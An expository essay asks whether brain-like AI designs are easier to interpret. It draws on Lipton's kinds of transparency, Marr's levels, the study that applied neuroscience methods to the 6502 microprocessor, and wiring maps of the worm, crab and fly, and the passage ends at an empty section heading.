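# Whether biological plausibility makes AI systems more interpretable

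## What is claimed, and what would count as understanding

Biological plausibility is the degree to which an AI system's parts, wiring, learning rule or overall algorithm match what neuroscientists know about nervous systems. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can use a system's internals to explain and predict its behaviour. The two are defined independently, but researchers in several programmes hold that they go together, and that people can understand AI built on the brain's principles even though they cannot understand ordinary deep networks.

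An ordinary deep network consists of layers of simple units, with a number (a weight) on each connection. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come out right, and nobody chooses any single weight. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he took from his co-founder Chris Olah. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) notes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines in an ordinary course. Training then sets millions of weights. A researcher can inspect every one of them, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who could explain how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

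### The claim and who makes it

The strongest claim is that a brain-like system is explainable by design. On this view, its biological design lets a person read the reasons for its behaviour directly from its structure, without later analysis, even when the system is large enough to be useful. Weaker versions (that brain-like design helps an analyst somewhat, or helps in small systems) are easier to defend but would give little reason to abandon deep learning.

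Three research programmes make some version of the claim that biological plausibility makes AI systems more interpretable. Active inference is a theory in which an agent perceives and acts by updating a generative model, an explicit probability model of how hidden states of the world produce observations, so as to reduce expected surprise. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023) states that committing to such a model "dissolves the explainability problem". Liquid networks are small recurrent networks whose neurons change their speed of response with their input. IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), which announced a liquid network that steers a car, includes the developers' report that they could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. Cortical models copy the cortical column, a repeated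 vertical unit of the neocortex that some theories treat as a complete learning module. The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* lists interpretability as an aim for the first generation of such systems, which began with Monty.

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) make a more general argument in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*. They observe that models people already find easy to read, such as decision trees, avoid tangling many input variables together. Modern graphics chips make such tangling easy because they move huge volumes of information between parts at high speed. The fibres between biological neurons carry less information, and more slowly. Seet and colleagues argue that engineers working with hardware like that would have to keep each computation local and make each node do more, and that the result would be easier to analyse. They acknowledge that this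 is reasoning by analogy, and they have not built such a machine.

### Four meanings of "brain-like"

"Biologically plausible" can mean many things. In a survey of brain-inspired AI, Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) count spiking signals and synaptic plasticity as brain principles, but they also hold that transformer attention, the core mechanism of today's large language models, mirrors processes in the cortex. If that is enough to make a system brain-like, then these notoriously opaque models already qualify, and there is nothing left to compare brain-like systems with. Love (2020), in *Levels of biological plausibility*, argues that appeals to biological plausibility are often vacuous because no single level of description is the "true" biology, and that scientists should instead name the specific findings a model ought to match. It therefore helps to separate four things a designer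 might copy from the brain, because each gives a different reason to expect the system to be interpretable.

A designer can copy the wiring of a nervous system and its neurons. Most cells in a nervous system do not connect to most others, and a person can follow a signal more easily through few connections than through many. Some evidence that sparse wiring helps comes from Brain-Inspired Modular Training, a method cited by Seet and colleagues that penalises long connections between neurons during training. Its developers reported more modular, more interpretable networks with slightly worse performance, but they reported this only for small tasks. Copying the neurons more closely, however, could make each unit harder to describe, because real neurons are complicated. Seet and colleagues concede that biological networks are hard to call interpretable in the sense that applies to AI models,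 partly because what a neuron computes does not match the functions people use in mathematical description.

A designer can copy the brain's learning rule. Deep networks learn by backpropagation, which sends an error signal back from the output and adjusts weights throughout the network. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes the established mechanism in the brain as associative, or Hebbian, meaning that cells that are active together strengthen their connection using only local information. Such a rule could help interpretability if each experience changed the network in one place, where a person could later find the change. But a simple rule can still produce a very complicated network, as Lillicrap and Kording describe for deep networks, whose learning rule fits on a page.

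A designer can copy the algorithm, meaning the steps and representations that a theory attributes to the brain, and implement it in whatever material is convenient. Active inference and Monty are both examples of this approach. Leadholm and colleagues say their results do not aim at biological realism in the implementation, and the Thousand Brains Project left out some lower-level neuroscience, including grid cells and active dendrites, so that its developers could visualise and debug the system. This is a problem for the strong claim, because in this case leaving biology out made the system easier to read. Its explicit structure is left as the explanation for its readability. Albarracin and colleagues make a similar point about generative models, whose factors have labels that a person can read, but a programmer with no interest in the brain could also label variables.

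Finally, a designer can aim for human-like thought by building a system that sorts the world into the concepts people use or reasons in the steps they do. This is appealing because anyone interpreting the system already knows those concepts and steps. The system does not need to resemble a brain, and could run on ordinary hardware with ordinary units.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

"Interpretable" is used as loosely as "brain-like". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers routinely call models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished three kinds of transparency that they conflate.

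Simulatability, the strictest criterion, requires that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. Lipton thinks the vagueness of "reasonable" spans only a few orders of magnitude, because human patience is limited. A model's size therefore matters more than its type. A linear model with a great many inputs fails the test, and a compact neural network may do better than a deep decision tree. Any system with a couple of dozen neurons has an advantage on this test, whether or not it is biologically plausible.

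A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A node in a medical decision tree, for example, might be labelled "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns against taking such labels at face value. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A variable's role can therefore change while its label stays the same, which is directly relevant to any system promoted for having named variables.

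Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks and concluded that researchers do not understand how the training methods work. Lillicrap and Kording say that researchers undeniably do. They disagree with Lipton less than it seems, because they mean that people know the training procedure and can vary it usefully, while Lipton wants to know in advance what solution it will reach. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's term but applies it to the mathematical process from input to output, which must be open to scrutiny. Almost any network with published weights would meet that definition, so it is not much use for telling brain-like systems from others.

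Lipton adds that human beings have none of these three properties. People do explain their decisions, but they may decide by one process and explain by another. This is the most direct objection to the idea that copying the brain makes AI more interpretable, because the brain is itself a black box. A defender can correctly reply that an engineer can inspect every variable in a system that borrows a principle from the brain, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. But an engineer can also inspect every variable in an ordinary deep network, so complete access does not set the brain-like system apart.

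### Marr's three levels

Neuroscientists have their own scheme for describing what they have understood about a system. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level), the steps and representations it uses (the algorithmic level) and the physical parts that carry them out (the implementation level). *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these levels with a cash register. The problem it solves is addition. One possible algorithm writes the amounts as decimal digits and adds them column by column from the right, carrying when a sum reaches ten; a different machine could work in binary. The implementation may be gears or a silicon chip.

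Understanding one level is not enough to understand the others. Many arrangements of gears can carry out the same algorithm, so a full description of the gears contains more information than the algorithm does. But Love argues that this description does not contain the higher-level concepts. A person could list every gear in the register and never arrive at the idea of carrying. He and colleagues note that, similarly, a complete map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* (its connectome) did not by itself explain the animal's behaviour.

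Marr's levels also help identify a common error, which is to treat a description of a goal as an account of the mechanism. *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, a 2025 critique, argues that researchers who treat the brain as a probability calculator move between the levels without committing to any of them, and so offer a well-specified goal in place of a mechanism nobody has shown. Claims about interpretable AI can contain the same error, since an agent's goal may be clearly specified while the mechanism that pursues it is as obscure as any other.

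### What researchers look for inside

People who study the inside of a trained network usually look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as an edge in a picture or the idea of the Golden Gate Bridge, and it often corresponds to a pattern across many units. To find out what a single unit responds to, a researcher can plot its tuning curve, which shows how strongly the unit responds as some aspect of the world varies. For example, a cell in the visual system might fire most for a line at one angle and less as the line turns away from that angle.

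Tuning curves can mislead because of superposition. Networks trained to do well on a task tend to store more features than they have units by letting features share units, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. An experimenter who varies only the slant of a line will get a tidy curve from such a unit and miss everything else it does. Sparsity, which can mean few connections or few units active at a time, is one proposed remedy, but it is not guaranteed to work. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) points out that compact networks, including liquid ones, give an analyst fewer neurons to examine, but the responses may still be entangled across those neurons.

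Researchers also remove or silence a part of a system and watch what changes. AI researchers call this ablation and neuroscientists call it a lesion. Ablation, tuning curves and many newer tools are forms of post-hoc analysis, the study of a system after training to find out how it works. Another example is the saliency map, which marks the regions of an image that most influence the output. Lipton cautions that a saliency map may look very different after a change to a single pixel. Post-hoc analysis is a respectable approach, but if a brain-like system can be understood only through recordings and ablations, it is not explainable by design, and its advocates have to study it the same way other researchers study ordinary networks.

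### Three questions for any such system

All this comes down to three questions that one can put to any system on offer as brain-like and readable.

1. What can a person read directly from the system as it stands?
2. Does that reading predict what the system will do after someone alters it?
3. Does the reading still work when the system grows?

An answer to the question about direct reading should specify which parts can be read, at which of Marr's levels, and in which of Lipton's senses. The question about alteration is a safeguard against accepting an explanation just because it sounds plausible. Seet and colleagues describe a strict version of the test, the interchange intervention, in which a researcher copies an internal state from one run into another and checks whether the proposed explanation correctly predicts the result. Suppose someone claims that a certain wheel in the cash register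 holds the carried digit. That wheel should stand at 1 while the machine adds 7 and 5. If the claim is right, forcing the wheel to 1 while the machine adds 21 and 32, which involves no carrying, will make the register show 63 instead of 53. The researcher has to use the reading to predict this result before intervening, because merely changing the behaviour would prove little. Doctors alter people's behaviour with deep brain stimulation without understanding the circuits involved, and engineers steer language models by adding to their internal activity with similarly little understanding.

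Growth may well be the hardest of the three. Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses, where three rules are enough for unbeatable play, with Go, where nobody has found a short set of rules for judging a position. When they wrote, nobody had managed to compress networks that classify everyday photographs below roughly 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions were unintelligible to people. They argue that this is because most of what a capable system knows comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary detail. For example, no principle predicts that balloons are rubber or foil, or that clowns carry them. If they are right, the problem applies to any system that learns about a complicated world, including a brain-like one. They also raise the possibility that real brains have properties, such as strong modularity, that make them easier to understand than artificial networks.

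The models in these programmes are getting larger. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) reports liquid-inspired models of up to 8.3 billion parameters, yet the developers of the car-steering network said in IST Austria's announcement that larger deep learning models could not be as interpretable as theirs. A tiny network may be readable simply because it is tiny, so before crediting the biology one would want to see an ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same task and examined with the same care.

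## Neuroscience's methods tried on a microprocessor

Whether a brain-like system looks readable depends partly on the tools used to examine it. Bad tools can make a readable system look opaque or produce a neat but false account of it. One way to check the tools is to try them on a machine that engineers already understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip from early video games. Many of the results looked like results from brains, but they gave very little understanding of the chip.

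### The broken radio

The idea came from molecular biology. Lazebnik (2002) studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and was puzzled that his field seemed to understand its subject less as the facts accumulated. His old mathematics teacher had recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution, so in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* he imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts.

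The biologists buy many identical working radios, open them, sort the parts by shape and colour, and then remove parts one at a time. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose removal silences the radio. The wire leads to a long, extendable metal object (evidently the aerial), which is named the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that some radios play without it but need a graphite object, which is named the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. Eventually the biologists catalogue every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. They can then fix a radio in which one part has visibly burnt out, but probably not one in which several adjustable parts are out of tune, because that fault doesn't show in the parts' appearance or wiring.

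A trained repairman could fix the radio, and Lazebnik thinks the difference between him and the biologists is the language they use. Engineers draw circuits in standard symbols with quantities attached, and can recognise a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen. Biologists draw a favourite protein with arrows around it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) adapted the story to neuroscience as a thought experiment, and Jonas and Kording then carried out a version of it.

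### The chip and its "behaviours"

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game system. A team called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. This produced a netlist, a full list of components and connections, which Jonas and Kording treat as the chip's connectome. The netlist is accurate enough that a simulator based on it runs the original games. The simulator gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each second.

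Three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) served as the chip's behaviours, each run for ten seconds of simulated time. Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and the hardware that reads the joystick had not yet been reconstructed.

A microprocessor is in most respects an easier subject than a brain. It has one type of transistor where a brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it has far fewer modules, and it does exactly the same thing every time. The experimenter can also measure or alter anything in it. On his project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas explains that this matters because nobody knows what the right answer would be for a fly's brain, so nobody can tell whether a method of analysis works on it.

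### One addition, from instruction to transistor

People do know what a correct explanation of the chip looks like. Suppose a program needs to add 5 and 3, held in two registers (small stores of eight binary digits each). The processor fetches the add instruction from memory. The decoder converts the instruction into electrical signals that connect the two registers to the arithmetic logic unit and set it to add.

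The arithmetic logic unit contains an adder for eight-digit binary numbers, made up of single-digit adders. In binary, 5 is 00000101 and 3 is 00000011. The rightmost adder receives 1 and 1, outputs 0 and passes a carry of 1 to the next adder. That adder receives 0, 1 and the carry, so it also outputs 0 and carries 1. The third receives 1, 0 and the carry, with the same result. The fourth receives two 0s and the carry, and outputs 1. The answer is 00001000, or 8, which the processor stores in a register.

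Each one-digit adder consists of logic gates, and each gate follows a short table. A NAND gate, for instance, outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. It does this with two transistors in a row between the output wire and ground, and a third component that holds the wire at a high voltage. When both transistors are on, they drain the wire and the output falls to 0; otherwise it stays at 1.

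This account covers all three of Marr's levels and passes the test of alteration from the previous section. Anyone who has followed it can predict what will happen if an experimenter holds the first carry at 0. The second and third adders will output 1, the fourth will output 0, and the register will show 6. The account also applies to larger adders. An adder for 64-digit numbers can use the same one-digit adder 64 times, so a reader needs no new idea to understand it. Jonas and Kording asked whether neuroscience's methods would lead an analyst even close to this kind of description.

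### Wiring and lesions

They began with the wiring, using an algorithm they had devised in earlier work on connectomes to group cells by their pattern of connections. Applied to the part of the chip that holds three registers, it separated transistors that store a value in time with the clock, transistors that mostly invert a signal, and transistors that control the transfer of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. These groupings are not wrong, but an analyst could easily mistake them for different types of component, when the chip has only one type. The groups reflect a mixture of local and chip-wide circuitry and do not show what the circuit is for.

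The next experiment was the one that attracted most attention. Jonas and Kording interfered with every transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. They call this a lesion, although in practice they forced the transistor permanently on, and a game counted as working if it drew its first frame. Interference with 1,565 transistors made no difference, and interference with 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The counts add up to 3,511, one too many, which does not affect the argument.)

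The transistors whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong do simple jobs, such as forming part of an adder. Donkey Kong happened to need those jobs done before its first frame, and the other games did not. A neuroscientist might interpret these results as the discovery of "Donkey Kong transistors", but that label doesn't help predict anything about a fourth game. The interpretation is wrong even though the lesion results are causal, which neuroscientists usually regard as the best kind of evidence.

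Lesions may be somewhat more informative in brains than in chips. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster notes that damage to neurons tends to change behaviour subtly, whereas damage to a chip either crashes the program or leaves it running. He cites a study in which Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of larval zebrafish cells whose activity was correlated with swimming. The effects varied a great deal, and the fish swam more often after losing one area that researchers had thought important for swimming. A graded and surprising result like that gives an analyst more information than a crash does. Even so, Benster doubts that the lesion experiment alone would pass Jonas and Kording's test.

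### Tuning curves, spike words and rhythms

Jonas and Kording treated transistors like neurons by counting each switch from off to on as a "spike". They plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, some with a single clean peak like that of a visual cell's curve.

Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they displayed directly set a pixel's brightness. The tuning curves probably arose because both the chip's work and the screen's appearance change over the stages of a game. An analyst could not tell this from the curves alone. The same problem occurs in brains, where a neuron can show tuning because it computes something, supplies input to the computation, or receives the result.

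Jonas and Kording also analyzed spike words, the patterns of which units in a group fire together in a brief moment. Among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders, most pairs were very weakly correlated, but assuming that the transistors acted independently gave badly wrong predictions of how many would switch at once. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations within groups in nervous tissue, and they often hope it will show how neurons interact. The chip produces nearly the same statistics from very simple interactions, which suggests that a wide range of mechanisms can produce them.

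Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching of neighbouring transistors and smoothed it over time to imitate the local field potential, the summed electrical activity that an electrode picks up from a patch of brain. The averages looked rather like brain recordings. Different regions had different rhythms, and power fell with frequency in roughly the way that some neuroscientists take as a sign that a brain organises itself to sit at the boundary between order and disorder. Nobody designed the 6502 to do this, and its rhythms are by-products of its work that reveal little about how information moves through it. Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper peaks in the frequencies, so the resemblance surprised them.

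### Granger causality and a better-trained rival

To test for Granger causality, an analyst predicts a signal from its own past and checks whether adding a second signal's past improves the forecast. Jonas and Kording applied this test to the averaged activity of five regions of the chip. Some of the results were correct, but an analyst could not have told which without knowing the chip's design. The test correctly showed the decoder influencing the status bits, which record facts about the latest result, and the registers influencing the accumulator, where the chip collects results. It also wrongly showed the two parts of the decoder communicating during Donkey Kong, although they work independently, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall.

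This was partly a weakness of one method. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, disturbed the same chip's transistors one at a time and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. They trained a neural network on half of the transistors to tell cause-and-effect pairs from unrelated ones by their activity alone, then tested it on the other half. On a measure of precision where 1 is perfect, the network averaged 0.48 for Donkey Kong, while Granger causality averaged 0.13. The network did about as well on the other two games, which were not used in training.

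So better tools can extract more from the same data. But the network needed thousands of examples for which Wang and Kording already knew the answer. The influences also changed from moment to moment. One transistor affected few or no others at two of the moments they tested and a great many at a third. Another affected none at the moment they tested it, although wires connect it to its neighbours. A wiring diagram does not show which connections matter at a given instant, and even with a perfect list of influences, an analyst would still have to work out that some of them together make up an adder.

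### Six components and 25 known signals

The last analysis applied matrix factorisation to every transistor at once. This method describes the activity of many units as a mixture of a few underlying patterns that rise and fall over time. Jonas and Kording set the number of patterns to six by hand because this gave the most interpretable results. They compared the patterns with 25 signals known to be meaningful inside the chip. Two patterns closely matched the two phases of the clock, and another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

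These matches are real and probably the best result of the exercise, but they are modest. The clock and the read-write signal explain almost nothing about how the processor carries out an instruction. Jonas and Kording could also recognise them only because they had the 25 signals to compare against. Without those, they would have had six patterns they couldn't identify. In brain research, scientists who find a match between a pattern and some variable often say that the brain "cares about" that variable. The chip does depend on its clock, but knowing that is not enough to understand how the chip works.

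### What the failure shows

Jonas and Kording's main conclusion seems right. They had the microprocessor's complete wiring, perfect recordings and unlimited freedom to experiment, but these did not explain how it works. Engineers' complete access to neural networks may likewise not be enough to explain them.

The 6502 is among the best-understood machines in existence, so the failure of one set of tools does not show that the chip resists interpretation. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, reasons that if complete knowledge of 3,510 transistors "resists interpretation", a language model with billions of parameters must be worse. He proposes building AI from structurally distinct, brain-inspired modules instead. But the 6502 already has distinct modules in a clear hierarchy, and the tools did not find them. Modular structure helps people who know what the modules are. Seol's designers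 would know because they would have specified the modules in advance, so any gain in interpretability would come from explicit structure, as it does in Monty's case.

Engineers do recover the workings of unlabelled chips. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of hardware reverse engineering, they usually divide the gates into groups, identify the modules, recover the algorithm and then make sense of the whole. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) describes a case in which they found the arithmetic in an unlabelled circuit by scanning for chains of connected carry gates, a recurring pattern in adders and counters. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models can now reconstruct higher-level operations from anonymous gates without ready-made templates, although their training text presumably contains a good deal about adders. These engineers start from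 gates, one level above transistors, but their main advantage is that they know what sort of thing a designer would have built. Jonas and Kording likewise say that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

### Engineered levels and learned ones

Many neuroscientists objected to the comparison between chips and brains. Jonas told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that when he presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience loved it and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He said that any number of programs can run on one processor, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware", and it changes whenever the animal learns.

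A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, develops this into what is probably the most important reply. Engineers deliberately make the levels of a computer independent of each other. The 6502's designers and Donkey Kong's programmers could each work without thinking about the other's level, so a transistor's activity has no stable connection with anything on the screen. Learning, by contrast, adjusts the parts of a brain or a neural network according to how well the whole performs in its surroundings, which ties the internal states more closely to things in the world. The essay gives examples from neuroscience, such as neurons that respond to one particular celebrity and recordings from which researchers can read an animal's future path, and adds that similar methods have found many interpretable units inside language models.

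If this is right, the same tools should work better on trained networks than on the 6502, and the benefit would not be specific to brain-like networks, because ordinary networks learn too. The essay offers this explanation as a guess, however, and does not claim that we understand brains or language models the way engineers understand a car's ignition. There is also evidence that tuning curves can mislead even in networks that learn. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, reviews studies in which sharply tuned units mattered much less to a trained network's performance than neuroscientists had assumed. In some of them, stronger tuning went with worse performance.

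Jonas and Kording anticipated part of the objection. They concede that brains are analogue, evolved and massively parallel, that turning a transistor's states into "spikes" may be artificial, and that one should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. But they see little reason to expect their methods to reveal more about a brain, since brains also have modules, rhythms and a few connections that matter more than the rest. That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They tested one engineered chip that does not learn, so the experiment cannot show how the methods perform on a system that does. Lindsay proposes trained networks as a better test bed. Researchers can observe and alter them as freely as a chip, and since nobody knows the answer beforehand, an analyst has to test an explanation by using it to predict the result of a new experiment.

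### Simpler tasks

The choice of behaviour also made the chip harder to analyse than necessary. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, so much of what the chip can do never appeared in the data. Starting a game also involves many operations at once. They accept that the lesions would have been much more informative if they had controlled the exact code the chip was running, for example by having it repeat one mathematical operation at every step. Transistors whose loss spoiled only addition would then have been good candidates for parts of the adder. They chose the games partly because neuroscientists usually cannot find a behaviour that uses only one of the brain's operations.

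Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University made a related complaint to Communications of the ACM. He said that one group's failure with general-purpose methods does not mean that a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools and theories. He agreed that more data would not be enough, and compared neuroscience to astronomy before Newton, when astronomers had recorded the motions of the planets in detail but could not explain them.

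Benster describes an experiment that might well have worked on the chip. A researcher would first apply voltages to a single transistor to learn what it does, then stimulate a few together to discover the logic gates, then feed inputs to a small circuit and recognise an adder from its outputs. With the wiring diagram, the researcher could assemble these pieces into the hierarchy engineers use. For a brain, Benster thinks the first step is largely done, because physiologists understand well how a single neuron fires. The next step requires knowing which groups of neurons to treat as a unit, and nobody knows whether a brain divides into such units.

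## Worm, crab and fly: nervous systems small enough to map

Biologists have mapped most of the wiring in a few animals with small nervous systems, and they know it nearly as well as engineers know the microprocessor's. If the brain's organisation makes a system easy to understand, the effect should be easiest to see in these animals. Researchers know the roundworm *C. elegans*, the stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters, and the fruit fly especially well. They can explain some of what each one does, and in the fly they can often predict the result of an experiment before doing it. But in all three, they have needed more than the wiring diagram.

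### The worm's wires and its wireless signals

The adult hermaphrodite worm has 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986. They can find the same neurons in every worm, and most connections recur from animal to animal. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, the map still had a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons make contact, but often not how strong a connection is, how fast it acts, or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured these properties directly. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to a pulse of light and fluoresce when active. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the activity of the others in the head. They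 measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 pairs (6%) passed a strict test for a reliable response, and about a tenth of those responses were inhibitory.

The wiring partly predicted these results, since directly connected neurons were more likely to influence each other than neurons several steps apart. Yet a large fraction of the directly connected pairs passed an equally strict test for having no influence. Because a signal can reach a neuron by many routes, Randi and colleagues also simulated the whole network, basing the strength of each connection on its number of synapses and inferring its sign from gene expression. Over all pairs, the simulation's predictions fitted the measured responses worse than assuming the average response for every pair.

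Part of the problem is that a connection's strength and sign are hard to infer from anatomy. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY because it also releases another. Randi and colleagues therefore used a computer to find the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but remained poor.

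Another cause is that neurons also communicate without direct connections. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. They responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in mutants with a defect in neuropeptide release. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate only in this way, which they consider a lower bound.

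These two causes do not explain the whole mismatch. The wiring predicted signals somewhat better in the mutants than in normal worms, but still poorly. Some of the disagreement may come from the simulation's other assumptions, or from the experiment. The engineered worms were much less active than ordinary ones, and Randi and colleagues immobilised them for the recordings. Responses to the same stimulus also varied between trials in size and even in sign.

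The measured map predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, but it is essentially a table of which neurons respond to which. For instance, it records that stimulating AVE activates AVA, and other experiments have linked both neurons to moving backwards. The map doesn't explain how the worm decides to back up. In Marr's terms, it adds detail at the level of implementation but doesn't identify the algorithm.

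### The crab's stomach rhythm

For the crab, by contrast, neuroscientists have something like an algorithm. The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons, drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. In the faster of its two rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, three groups of cells fire in bursts in a fixed order, and the cycle repeats about every one and a half seconds in lobsters.

The rhythm begins with a pacemaker, a group of three neurons that burst without outside prompting. Each burst inhibits two kinds of follower, the LP neuron and the PY neurons. When the inhibition wears off, the followers rebound and fire bursts too. LP rebounds first because most of its inhibition is fast, while PY receives more slow inhibition. The cycle repeats when the pacemaker bursts again.

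If this explanation is right, swapping the fast and slow inhibition should make PY fire before LP. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) found simulated circuits with the swapped arrangement, and PY did fire first.

They mainly wanted to know how precisely an animal must set the properties of its neurons and synapses to produce the rhythm. They built a model with one cell for the pacemaker, one for LP and one for PY, linked by seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell, and used five or six versions of each cell. Then they simulated every combination, 20,250,000 circuits in all.

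About 20% of the circuits produced the three bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared the circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measurements, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, fell within the animals' range on all 15. These circuits included every combination of cell versions. Six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested, including zero, but the synapse from LP to PY was almost always weak.

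Many of these circuits were hard to tell apart by their output. Prinz and colleagues picked three of them and looked for others that differed from each by less than 10% on all 15 measurements. They found between 207 and 633 circuits in each group, and most synapse strengths still varied over the full range. Circuits with identical synapses could also produce very different rhythms because their cells differed.

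A correct output therefore does not identify the mechanism. Someone who records a perfect pyloric rhythm can rule out nearly 98% of the simulated circuits but cannot tell which of the remaining 452,516 produced it. These circuits all use the same general algorithm, a pacemaker with rebounding followers, which is why textbooks can explain the rhythm at all. But the details matter when conditions change. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reported that crabs keep up the rhythm through large changes in temperature and acidity, but that extreme changes make it "crash" in ways that reveal differences between individuals. An explanation that applies to every healthy crab therefore will not predict which crab's rhythm fails first.

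The simulations do not prove that real animals vary this much. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can settle how nervous systems are built. The best answer to them is Marder's report that, in real animals, many of the properties that matter to the circuit vary two- to sixfold. The simulation result also does not depend on the realistic neurons that Prinz and colleagues used. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* used artificial evolution and much simpler artificial neurons to produce circuits with closely matched pyloric rhythms. Seven of the circuits' 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

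### Motion vision in the fly

The fruit fly's brain is far larger than either of these, with more than 125,000 neurons in the central brain alone, and wiring diagrams have had their greatest successes there. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) asked how much they could predict about individual neurons from the neurons' connections and the job the neurons do together.

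Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network that copies the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The fly's visual system repeats nearly the same circuit in hundreds of columns, so they assumed that neurons of the same type behave identically wherever they are. This left only 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. They set these numbers by training the network with backpropagation to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

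They trained 50 such networks and compared the ten best with results from 26 published studies. Experiments had already shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The median prediction of the ten networks was right for all 32, and the single best network was right for 30. The networks also identified T4 and T5, the fly's well-known motion detectors. Predicting both light responses and motion detection well required the detailed wiring and the training. Networks with the fly's wiring but random settings predicted light responses well and motion detection badly, while trained networks that had only a coarse map of which cell types connect did poorly.

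The 50 networks did not all use the same mechanism, however. One subtype of T4 detects upward motion in the fly. Some networks reproduced this, but in others the subtype detected downward motion, and in a third group it had no preferred direction. The average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct solution scored best, but only barely. In the networks with the wrong direction, two of the cell types that feed T4 had swapped their preferences for light and dark. As with the crab, circuits that performed almost equally well worked differently inside, even though this network had complete wiring and a demanding task. A single measurement of T4's preferred direction in a real fly is enough to select the right group of networks, and those networks also have the correct light and dark preferences in the two input cell types.

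### Feeding and grooming

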